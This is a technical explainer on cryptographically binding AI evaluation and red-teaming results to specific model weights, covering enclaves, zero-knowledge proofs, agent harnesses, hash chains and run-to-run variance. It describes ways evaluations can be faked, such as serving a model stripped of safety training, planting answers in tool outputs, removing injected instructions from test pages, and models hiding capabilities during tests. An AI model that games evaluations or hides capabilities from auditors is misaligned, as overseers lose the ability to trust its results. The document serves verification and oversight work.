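# Attesting AI agent evaluations and human red-teaming when the environment lies outside the proof

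## What does it mean to bind an evaluation result to a model?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. Developers evaluate their own models, and government institutes and independent auditors also run evaluations. The simplest kind is a benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. In an agent evaluation, the model works through a task over many steps, calling software tools, opening web pages or acting in a simulated system. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke the model into harmful or forbidden behaviour. For all of these, the public usually sees a score in a report.

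A score alone does not show how it was produced. Suppose a developer reports that its browsing agent completed a certain share of 200 tasks. An outsider cannot tell whether the developer tested the model it now sells or a stronger one, whether it counted all 200 tasks, or whether it used the published scoring program. An honest developer may also have mixed up two versions. Customers who reach the model only through an online interface cannot inspect its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what a provider could quietly substitute behind a model's name to save money, including a smaller model, coarser number formats, a truncated context, a cheaper hidden prompt and a reduced reasoning budget. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) describes a "Volkswagen scenario",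 in which a vendor trains a model for safety, which lowers its performance, publishes the safety results, and then serves customers the version without the safety training.

To bind an evaluation result is to link it to a specific model, code and data, so that nobody can swap any of them without detection. Binding does not make the test a good one. For example, a developer can train a model to do well on one benchmark and then truthfully prove that it does well on that benchmark.

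### The building blocks

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A few dozen characters can therefore identify a weight file of many gigabytes.

A commitment is a short value, usually a hash, that someone publishes in advance to fix some data without revealing them. If the data are easy to guess, the publisher mixes in a random number before hashing, because otherwise an outsider could hash every likely candidate and look for a match. A developer can commit to its weights and an evaluator to its questions. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the company that trained the model commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test inputs, so the company cannot tune the model to the test.

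Commitments fix the inputs to an evaluation, but they do not show that anyone ran the committed model on the committed questions, or that the published score was the result. Two main tools can show this, one mathematical and one built into hardware.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. A developer can use one to show that the weights with a given hash produce specific answers to specific questions, while keeping the weights secret. A developer who cheats has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.

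The hardware tool is the enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is an area of a processor or a whole virtual machine that the chip isolates from the rest of the computer. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the central mechanism, in which the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. This is meant to prevent even the machine's operator from reading or altering what happens inside.

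An outsider still needs to know what software the enclave is running. As the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the code and configuration that it loads, and this hash is called the measurement. The chip signs the measurement with a private key. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the chip derives this key from secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The signed statement, called an attestation, can also carry extra data, such as the hash of an output. The person checking it supplies a fresh random number that the signed statement must contain, so that an old attestation can't be presented as new.

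A measurement is an opaque number until someone connects it to readable source code. The usual way to do this is with a reproducible build, where the publisher releases source code that anyone can compile into exactly the same file, which therefore has the same hash. Someone also has to read the source. In an example from Trask and colleagues, an enclave that runs a remote-login service would produce a valid attestation, but an administrator could then log in and change the software.

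The last piece is the transparency log, a public record that people can add to but nobody can alter or delete entries from without being noticed. A log can record in advance which configuration counts as correct. In the scheme from *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a funding agency that scores applications with AI signs a list of approved hashes for the model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software, and stores the list in such a log. An independent verifier compares every attestation with the list, so the agency cannot redefine the approved configuration later.

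### A benchmark inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combined these pieces into a complete protocol for the benchmark case. Their setting has a model provider who will not hand over the weights, an auditor who will not show the test to the provider, and a rented cloud machine that neither of them controls. The audit runs as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and generates a fresh pair of encryption keys. It publishes an attestation that contains the measurement of the image and the public key.
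2. The provider and the auditor each check the attestation. The provider then encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test code and test data, in such a way that only this enclave can decrypt them.
3. The enclave decrypts both packages and runs the test code against the model in a sandbox, a sealed compartment that keeps malicious code in either package from tampering with the rest of the system.
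4. The test code outputs one aggregate result. The enclave hashes the model and the audit package, and publishes the result to a transparency log with an attestation that links the model hash, the audit hash and the result. It then shuts down.

The measurement covers only the software image. The weights arrive later over an encrypted channel, partly because including a file in the image of this type of enclave takes several times the file's size in memory. The chip therefore attests only to the software, which computes the model hash, so a reader has reason to trust the hash only if they have reason to trust the software.

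The chip's final signature has to cover the evaluation result as well as the two hashes. Otherwise, anyone who passes the documents on could attach a different score to a genuine attestation. The paper's text describes a signature that covers the result, but in its pseudocode the signature covers only the hashes, and the enclave publishes the result next to it. An implementation therefore has to follow the text.

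So far the protocol ties a score to the model that existed on the day of the audit. Customers want to know whether the score applies to the model they are using today, so Schnabl and colleagues add a serving protocol. A new enclave downloads the audit's attestation from the log, receives the provider's encrypted model, hashes it, and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. The customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives the reply with an attestation linking the model hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. This prevents the Volkswagen scenario if the customer checks the attestation. The customer can also take the attestation to a regulator if a model with a good audit score produces a bad answer.

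Large models may not fit into an enclave, so as an optional preparation step the provider can have an enclave produce a quantised copy, which uses fewer bits per weight, and publish an attestation that the copy came from the full model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the provider can then deploy the full model based on an audit of the copy. This supports a weaker claim than the rest of the protocol does, because the attestation proves only that one model was derived from the other. The two can still score differently, as the prototype suggests.

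The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave technology, which at the time ran only on CPUs, without a GPU. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available Meta model with 8 billion weights, reduced to 4 bits each. The team ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summarising news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages that may draw out toxic replies). For comparison, they repeated the tests without an enclave, both on the same kind of CPU and on a GPU, where the model used 16 bits per weight.

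| Run | Hardware | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4-bit model | 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4-bit model | 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 4-bit model | 8 processor cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, 16-bit model | L40S GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave does not seem to have lowered the accuracy, since the 4-bit model did about as badly outside it. With 500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of roughly two percentage points, so the three processor runs are hard to tell apart. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap between these runs and the GPU run to numerical precision and context size. On the other benchmarks, summaries scored 0.47 in the enclave and 0.58 on the GPU for similarity to reference summaries, while the rate of toxic replies hardly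 differed, at 2.4% and 2.6%.

The MMLU result shows why the audit hash has to include the scoring code. The enclave run scored 51.4% when the code counted unreadable answers as wrong and 57.4% when it excluded them. Both scores come from the same set of answers, so a signed score means little to a reader who cannot find out which rule produced it.

The paper's introduction puts the enclave prototype at 2.2 times the cost of ordinary processor inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The first figure matches the price table, but the second should be about 48, because the table lists $5.80 for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU. The figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with the processor without an enclave, at $2.61, and the paper's section on trade-offs uses it that way. Doing without a GPU therefore multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave roughly doubled it again. Speed was the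 more serious obstacle. If every step of the browsing agent produced 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the 8,000 steps of its evaluation would take about 25 days in the enclave and five and a half hours on the GPU.

Anyone who relies on such an audit accepts some trust assumptions, which are things a reader must believe without proof for the attested claim to hold. The main one is that the hardware maker is honest and its enclave resists attack, including physical attack by whoever has the machine. With Nitro, Amazon both designs the enclave technology and operates the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues note that the parties could repeat an audit on several makers' hardware and let each reader choose which attestation to believe. This strengthens the evidence for the score but weakens secrecy, because one broken enclave could leak the weights or the test.

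### The route through mathematics

Before *Attestable Audits*, South and colleagues proposed in 2024 to package proof with an evaluation result. Their "verifiable evaluation attestations" need no special hardware. Suppose a developer has a model *f* with private weights *W* and a public test of *N* questions *x*ᵢ with correct answers *y*ᵢ. Normally the developer publishes an average, such as the mean error (1/*N*) Σ |*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ)|, and readers have to trust it. In the new scheme, the developer publishes the average together with the hash *H*(*W*) of the weights and a proof that a model whose weights have this hash produced the answers behind the average.

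To make the proof, software first translates the model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic constraints that a correct run must satisfy. This yields a proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else. The developer runs the model on the test as usual, then generates a proof for each question that the recorded answer follows from the question and the hidden weights, and finally bundles the proofs. The simplest bundle exposes every answer, which some developers will not want because a competitor could train a copycat model on them. The developer can instead add a proof that discloses only the final score, but then somebody has to audit the scoring calculation inside it.

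The same keys can be used for checks after release. A customer who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that the audited weights produce it. South and colleagues concede that, because the provider makes this proof afterwards, it shows only that the provider *has* a model with the right hash that gives this answer, not that the provider used that model at the time. They argue that enough challenges on varied inputs make the difference unimportant in practice.

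The obstacle is the computing resources needed to produce a proof. The largest language model in their experiments was a miniature GPT with about 250,000 weights. Proving one inference took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte proving key, although a reader could verify the proof in under three seconds. A language model needs one such proof for every token it generates. Newer systems are much faster. Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and an input of 512 tokens, but that figure is the sum of separate measurements of the network's main operations, not the time for a complete proof of an evaluation. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), proving still takes roughly 10 to 1,000 times the resources of ordinary inference in published systems for which a baseline is reported.

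In return, the reader no longer has to trust a chip maker. They must still rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and, in the system of South and colleagues, on a one-time set-up ceremony that is secure as long as at least one of its many participants destroyed their secret random numbers. For anyone who wants to test a large commercial model today, though, the price difference is a strong reason to choose enclaves, and the trials between real organisations have used them.

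### From a stand-in model to Gemini

The first of these trials, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, took place in 2024. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to support this kind of isolation. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's secret test. Each side could examine a mock version of the other's material, write evaluation code against it, and then approve and sign the exact code that would run on the real version.

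The whole procedure took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the process, but it showed little about how the process would perform under load or with valuable assets at stake. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial had missed the central goal of protecting two organisations' actual confidential assets. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* said mutually confidential evaluation had worked on a small language model but still needed significant efficiency improvements before it could be used for frontier systems.

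On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that it had done this with one of its own commercial models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the project mainly as a remedy for benchmark contamination, the possibility that a model was trained on the test questions. "Double-blind" means that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Results are bound to a model as a by-product, because the attestation that assures the evaluator that its prompts stay secret also identifies the software that handled them.

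Two organizations each evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent auditing body, used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used a private set of prompts designed to draw out content that is harmful in Singapore's context. Google's weights and the evaluators' prompts travelled over encrypted connections into an enclave on Google's cloud, made up of an Intel processor and a single H100. The GPU's protection reduces computing speed by less than 5%, so this setup avoided the slowness of the Nitro prototype.

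In their technical report on the project, Trask and colleagues give neither a score nor the number of prompts. They say that AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and that its staff assessed them. Any score from that exercise therefore depends on the staff's judgement, and the enclave's attestation can cover at most the outputs they assessed.

The technical report also gives more detail than the announcement about who had to be trusted. In the design, each party reads the other's code before it runs. A company may black out code it wants to keep secret, as long as the hidden part calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google's software for running Gemini did not fit this scheme because it relied on proprietary components, and replacing them was too large an engineering job for the project. As a result, nobody outside Google inspected all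 of the code, which AVERI knew and accepted. The enclave's operating system is open source and Google publishes the reference values, but outsiders could not rebuild it and compare hashes because each build takes a private signing key as an input. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation.

Those concessions bear on Trask and colleagues' general argument for enclaves, which is that the cloud operator and the chip maker would have to collude to cheat. The argument is less reassuring here than when the cloud operator is a bystander, because Google owned the model under test, ran the cloud, supplied code that nobody else could fully read, and checked the attestation. An evaluator who wanted protection from Google still had to trust Google to a fair degree. The arrangement is much better than sending Google the prompts in readable form, and it guards well against the accidental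 leaks that worry benchmark designers most, but it does not fully protect against a determined model owner. The published procedure also has no counterpart to the serving protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, so it gives customers of the public Gemini service no way to confirm that the model answering them has the weights AVERI tested.

Better engineering could remove several of these weaknesses, and none of them comes from the nature of the test. In every case so far, including the MLCommons prompts and the public datasets of South and colleagues, the evaluator settles the full list of test inputs before the model produces its first answer, so one hash can cover everything the model received from outside. South and colleagues came close to the limit of this arrangement with HumanEval, a benchmark that scores a model by running the short programs it writes. They note that proving such a score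 without revealing the programs would also require proving the execution of the generated code. The browsing agent is well past that limit. The evaluator can hash the inputs beforehand for only 200 of its 8,000 model steps, the ones that open a task. The inputs to the other 7,800 depend on what websites and tools return while the agent is running.

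## Why does an agent's environment fall outside the proof?

A browsing agent consists of a language model, a web browser and a program called the harness, which connects the two. The harness gives the model its task, carries out the actions the model requests, and records what happens. The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets responses from, including websites, files, programs, outside services and sometimes people. A proof can cover what the model did but not the environment, because the environment's responses come from programs and people that the prover usually can't inspect and often can't consult again.

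### The agent loop

One of the browsing agent's 200 tasks might be to find a train ticket under €50 for a given date and put it in the basket. The harness sends the model general instructions, a list of available tools and the task. The model replies with some reasoning and a tool call, such as a request to open a railway company's website. The harness opens the page, adds its content to the text so far, and calls the model again. For simplicity, we assume that every task takes exactly 40 such steps, so the 200 tasks take 8,000 steps in all.

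Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, give a notation for this loop. They are interested in agents that trade or manage money on a computer that someone else controls, but the loop is the same. In a slightly adapted form, let *h*₀ be the opening text and *M* the model with its fixed weights. Step *j* then goes as follows:

1. The model reads the transcript so far and produces an output and a tool call: (*y*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ) = *M*(*h*ⱼ₋₁).
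2. The environment returns a response *r*ⱼ to the call *a*ⱼ.
3. The harness appends all three, so that the new transcript *h*ⱼ is *h*ⱼ₋₁ followed by *y*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ and *r*ⱼ.

Grigor and colleagues treat each tool as a mathematical function, which always gives the same response to the same request. A calculator works like this, but a ticket website doesn't, because seats sell out and prices change. A more accurate model gives the environment a state *s*, such as the list of unsold seats, so that (*r*ⱼ, *s*ⱼ) = *E*(*s*ⱼ₋₁, *a*ⱼ). On a real website, the state also changes while the agent does nothing, and only the company that runs the site can see it.

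By step 17 of a task, the model's input has several different origins:

| Input to step 17 | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer | Fixed in advance |
| Instructions, tool descriptions, task | Evaluator | Fixed in advance |
| Random numbers for choosing tokens | A seed that the developer cannot pick | Fixed in advance |
| Outputs and tool calls of steps 1 to 16 | Model | Computed |
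| Formatting and shortening of the transcript | Harness | Computed |
| Web pages and search results from steps 1 to 16 | Websites and search engine | Received |
| Error messages, time-outs, today's date | Network and clock | Received |

The seed is on the list because models usually draw each token at random from a set of likely ones. A developer who could choose the seed could try many and keep the reply they liked best.

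Commitments can cover the fixed inputs. The computed inputs follow from earlier inputs by known rules, so a proof can cover them too. The received inputs have no such rule to check. The harness can hash them on arrival, which prevents later changes to the record, but the hash doesn't show who produced them.

### What remains is a conditional claim

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes a proof of inference as showing that the committed model turns a committed input *x* into the output *y*. The proof does not show where *x* came from. This is not a problem in a benchmark, where the evaluator wrote the questions. At step 17 of the browsing task, however, *x* contains 16 responses from the environment, and the proof would be just as valid if the developer had typed them by hand.

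Proving all 40 steps of a task establishes a conditional claim that, *given* the responses *r*₁ to *r*₃₉, the model with this hash took the actions *a*₁ to *a*₄₀. This rules out a swap of models partway through and edits to what the model wrote. To remove the condition, one would also have to show that the environment really returned each response. Grigor and colleagues therefore define one relation for the model and a separate one for every tool, each with its own kind of evidence.

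Enclaves have the same limit. An enclave can sign a record of every byte that reached the model, but those bytes arrive over a network it does not control.

A dishonest developer could exploit this gap in several ways. In a test of ability, it could slip the correct answer into a search result. In a test of whether the agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in web pages, it could remove the instructions before the model reads the pages. The agent would then pass the test, and all 8,000 proofs would still be valid.

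Song says that FlashProve-Next does not protect the truth of external tool outputs. Tool responses enter that system's proof as part of the witness, the private data that the prover supplies. The proof checks how the text enters the model. For instance, the system splits tool responses into tokens separately from the instructions, so a web page cannot insert the special markers that structure a conversation. But a made-up page still passes if it goes through the same procedure.

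Grigor and colleagues handle the gap by assuming, in their threat model, that every outside component behaves as specified and that none colludes with whoever runs the agent. This is reasonable for a trading agent that reads a public price feed, since its operator has no control over the feed, but much less so for an evaluation, where the developer under test may itself run the simulated shop or the network connection to the web.

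The effects of the agent's actions also lie outside the proof. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. A proof can show that the model sent the booking request, but confirming that the reservation exists requires checking the database.

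### Four kinds of environment

How far anyone can close the gap depends on what is producing the responses.

A self-contained simulation is the easiest environment to include in a proof, because the evaluator has all of its code. Grigor and colleagues consider cryptographic proofs suitable for small local tools, and a calculator would be easy to include. A simulated web shop is much larger, since it needs at least a server and a database. In the OSWorld benchmark, as Anthropic describes it, the agent controls an entire operating system, and scripts afterwards inspect the files, settings and database contents.

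Besides being large, these programs keep changing their memory, and a proof must show that every value a program reads is the one last stored at that location. One way is to keep a tree of hashes over the whole memory. Allen and colleagues discuss this method in systems that settle disputes about computations, and note that every write then requires updating a branch of the tree. For a memory with a billion cells, that is about 30 hashes per write. Much of a neural network's work is easier to prove because it consists of the same large matrix multiplications every time. An enclave avoids the problem by running the simulation as ordinary software, but it requires trust in the hardware.

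When an agent uses an outside service, such as a search engine, a payment system or another company's model, the evaluator sees the requests and responses but not the program, and so can't translate the program into a circuit. The company behind the service could prove its own responses, but Grigor and colleagues point out that it would have to change its serving systems to do so. It has little reason to do that for someone else's evaluation.

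On the live web, even a copy of the site's code would not be enough to check an agent's run. A ticket site's response depends on the time, the visitor's location and what other customers have just bought, and the page may have changed by the time anyone checks. The correct answer can also change, as Anthropic notes for agents that do research online. A notarised web session, in which a third party takes part in the encrypted exchange, lets the agent's operator prove later what the server sent, but not that the content was true.

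People are the hardest case, because they don't run a program whose execution could be proved. When a red-teamer invents a tenth approach after nine refusals, no one can write down the computation that produced it. Some tests replace the person with a second language model. In the benchmark τ²-Bench, for example, a model plays the customer of a shop or an airline. The same kind of proof could cover that model's replies as well as the agent's, but the test no longer involves a person.

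A single task can combine several of these. The browsing agent's browser runs on the evaluator's machine, its search engine belongs to another company, and most of the pages it opens are on the live web.

### What it costs to prove the model's part

Until recently it hardly mattered that proofs don't cover the environment, because proving even the model's steps took too much computation. In December 2025 Grigor and colleagues judged proofs of inference practical only for small models. They cited about 15 seconds for LeNet-5, an image-recognition network with 61,000 weights, using EZKL, a general-purpose tool that translates many kinds of network into circuits. Systems built for language models need far less time per weight. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the 2024 system zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one inference of a model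 with 7 billion weights. On ordinary processors, proofs remain slow even for old models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 with only 16 tokens of context, using 32 processor threads.

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the inference of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on a single GPU. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that its responses came from that model.

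| System | Model | Time per proof | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZKL | LeNet-5, 61,000 weights | 15 s | One output |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 388 s | One inference |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 s | A whole reply, with prompt and reply totalling 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 s, averaged over batches of 24 | By default, one token that follows a text of 1,024 tokens |

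A Sable proof shows that the committed model produced exactly this reply to this prompt, including every random choice of a token and the point where the reply stopped. Solberg reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

To be this exact, Sable needs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Models normally use floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after each operation, so the order of the additions affects the result. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. GPUs add in whatever order is fastest, which depends on the software and on how many requests they are processing together. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then change too.

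The whole-number version of Qwen is slightly worse than the original, scoring 81.8% on MMLU instead of 83.2%. On a set of Wikipedia articles, its most likely next token differs from the original's at 13.7% of positions. Over 40 steps, an agent built on it would soon take different actions from one built on the original. The evaluator therefore has to run the whole-number version in the test, and the score applies to that version.

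At 92.5 seconds per step, proving the browsing agent's 8,000 steps would take one GPU about eight and a half days. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, the cost would be roughly $500. But many web pages would not fit in 4,096 tokens. With 16,384 tokens, the longest text Solberg measured, a proof takes 398 seconds, and the total rises to 37 days and about $2,200. The steps can be proved separately, so 40 GPUs could finish in a day, at a cost that an auditor of an open model could afford.

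Sable is unsuitable for a secret model because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Three evaluations of the browsing agent would require more proofs than that.

FlashProve hides the weights. Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an optimised server needs to read the same text. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a proof by default checks only that one token was the model's most likely continuation, and an optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Solberg adds that neither setting checks the random choice of tokens, and that a truncated reply passes as a complete one. This last gap is a weakness for agent tests because a developer could cut off a reply just before a harmful tool call.

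These shortcomings are engineering problems, and progress on them has been fast over the past year. But even a perfect proof that took no compute to produce would establish only the conditional claim.

### Why rerunning the evaluation does not settle the matter

A reader who doubts the result cannot reliably check it by running the 200 tasks again. For tests on the live web or with human testers, the second run would be a different test. Even when the evaluator can reset the environment exactly, the score changes between runs.

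*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. The runs used three models and two scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent). The score from a single run per task, which is how most papers compute it, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was chosen.

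Part of this variation comes from the random choice of tokens. Setting the "temperature" to 0 removes that randomness by making the model always take the most likely token. Even at that setting, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points, and rounding differences are a likely reason. Bjarnason and colleagues also found that runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and that these small differences grow into different strategies. If the browsing agent writes 500 tokens per step and 3% of a task is 600 tokens, two runs could diverge by the second step and visit different pages from then on.

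In an extreme case from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, three runs of the same agent on the same task scored between 0 and 0.679, where 1 is full completion. Each run started from an identical state. Resetting the environment is therefore not enough to make a run repeatable, although one selected task cannot show how common such gaps are.

These figures show roughly what a rerun of the browsing test could reveal. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. If individual browsing tasks vary as much, a score based on 200 of them has a standard deviation of about 1.5 × √(500/200), or 2.4 points. Two runs of the same model would then differ by more than 3 points over a third of the time. A developer that tested a slightly stronger model than the one it sells might gain 3 points, and a single rerun would not be enough to tell that gain from luck.

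Many reruns would give a precise estimate of the average score of the model on sale, but a published score from a single run could still differ from that average by more than 4 points by chance. The comparison becomes much more precise if the developer also publishes an average over several runs, as Bjarnason and colleagues recommend. With ten runs on each side, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 1 point, so a 3-point advantage would usually be detectable. However, each side would have to pay for 80,000 model steps, and matching averages would still not show which model produced any particular transcript.

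In safety tests, the individual transcript often matters most. Suppose the agent does something harmful in one task out of 200 on average. A rerun of all 200 tasks would contain no harmful action about 37% of the time, so a rerun without one would not show that the recorded incident was fake. To find out whether the model took the recorded action, a reader has to examine the original run.

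## How can every step of a run be tied to the same model weights?

The browsing agent's evaluation contains 8,000 model calls, and a developer may need to replace only a few of them to cheat. For example, the developer could switch to a stronger model whenever the agent gets stuck, or rewrite the one reply in which the agent did something harmful. The evidence therefore has to link every call to the committed weights. One way is to run the model in an enclave that signs each output as it is produced. The alternative is a replay check, in which someone records the run, later gives the model the recorded inputs again, and checks whether it would have produced the recorded outputs.

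### Signing each step in an enclave

The enclave starts as it does for a benchmark, with a measurement of its software and an attestation from the chip. An agent run then adds a signature for every model call:

1. The software in the enclave loads the weights and hashes them as they arrive. It stops if the hash differs from the developer's commitment.
2. It generates a fresh pair of keys for this run, the session key. The private half never leaves the enclave. The attestation contains the public half, the weight hash and the measurement.
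3. At each step, the software computes the model's output and signs the task number, the step number, a hash of the input and a hash of the output.
4. After the last step, it signs a closing record that gives the number of steps, and then erases the private key.

A reader who trusts the chip can follow this evidence from the chip's signature to the session key and then to each of the 8,000 outputs. The chip has to attest only once. NVIDIA says the attestation handshake typically happens once, at start-up, and does not slow down later requests. The signatures are ordinary digital signatures, which take a fraction of a millisecond each.

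The scheme works only if the software cannot change the model after hashing it. Inference software often can, by loading adapters (small sets of extra weights that alter a model's behaviour) or by passing a request to another model. Whoever reads the source code has to check that these functions are absent or that the signed record includes any use of them. A provider that spreads the work over several machines needs an attestation for each, all with the same weight hash.

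The hash must also come from the file that the software loads. Developers often publish one set of weights and run a quantised copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) tried to recreate the quantised files in four public repositories from the information their publishers disclosed. None of the recreated files in a common 4-bit format matched the published versions. After the researchers supplied two missing details about the conversion, seven of eight files matched bit for bit. A commitment to the original weights therefore does little to verify a quantised model unless the developer also publishes the exact conversion procedure.

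Signed responses are already a commercial product. Phala's *glm 5*, a catalogue page from a company that hosts models in enclaves, lists a modified version of Google's Gemma 4 whose responses carry a signature. The original refused all 100 requests in one set, while the modified version refused 11. Both could be called "Gemma 4", so a reader has to compare the weight hash as well as the name.

### What the enclave costs

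The Gemini trial used a single GPU, but the largest models need several. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a test on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, running on eight H200 GPUs. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran the test on an enclave platform from the company Tinfoil. Tinfoil published the results and has an interest in low figures because it sells the platform. Ordinary inference took 6.7% longer in the enclave than outside it. With interpretability hooks, the difference was 33.4%.

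The hooks are small pieces of code that copy the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, as each layer runs. Auditors want this access because some problems, such as a capability the model hides during tests, may not show in its answers.

The hooks slow inference so much because they increase the traffic between the computer's main processor and the GPU. To generate one token, the processor gives the GPU hundreds of instructions. Inference software normally records this sequence once, then has the GPU repeat it with a single command. The repeated sequence would skip the hooks, so the auditing tool turns recording off and the processor sends every instruction individually. In an enclave, each instruction has to cross an encrypted link, while the GPU's own calculations run at full speed.

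A second set of timings, from a different set-up, confirms that the hooks are not the main cause. The enclave added 11.1% to the time for ordinary inference, 33.1% with the recording turned off but no hooks, and 38.3% with hooks. These percentages compare each configuration inside and outside the enclave, so they don't show the full slowdown. Ordinary inference outside took 0.445 seconds, while inference with hooks inside took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. Most of that increase comes from turning off the recording, which would slow an auditor's work even without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest that a better tool could turn off the recording only for the layers under study. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* similarly judges the enclave hardware ready for production, but says the software that would give auditors controlled access to a model's internals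 still has to be built and tested.

For evaluations that need only the outputs, the overhead depends heavily on the set-up. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured it for a small Llama model on one H100. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, another Tinfoil publication, tested NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, as did Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) and Phala.

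| Source | GPU | Workload | Cost of the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | H100 | One request at a time | 15% lower throughput |
| Cai and colleagues | H100 | 64 requests at once | 3% lower throughput |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | Software adapted to enclaves, best case | About 1% more time per token |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | Unadapted software, many requests | About 30% more time per token |
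| Verma and Drean | B300 | Unadapted software, few requests | Over 100% more time per token |
| Khan and colleagues | B200 | Correctly configured system | Low single-digit percentage of throughput |
| Phala | B300 | Various models and configurations | 13–25% lower throughput |

An evaluator can reduce this overhead by running many of the 200 browsing tasks at once, since they are independent of each other. The overhead is high when an agent works on one task at a time, because it sends few requests. Running tasks together gives the GPU more work for each message it exchanges with the processor. Even if the running time doubled, a cryptographic proof would take far longer.

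### Preventing changes to the transcript

If the model runs outside an enclave, the developer's own computer writes the transcript, and the developer could edit it before showing it to anyone. A hash chain makes later edits detectable. Let *e*ⱼ be the record of step *j*, with the model's input, its output, the tool call and the response. After each step, the harness computes

*c*ⱼ = *H*(*c*ⱼ₋₁, *H*(*e*ⱼ)),

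where *H* is the hash function. The starting value *c*₀ is a hash of the commitments to the model, the task and the random seed. After step 40, the developer publishes *c*₄₀.

Suppose the developer later changes one word in step 17. This changes *H*(*e*₁₇), and therefore *c*₁₇ and every later value up to *c*₄₀. A reader who recomputes the chain gets a final value that doesn't match the published one. If the developer deletes step 17 instead, the reader combines step 18 with *c*₁₆ instead of *c*₁₇, and the final value again doesn't match. The developer can't repair the chain, because that would require finding a different transcript with the same hash.

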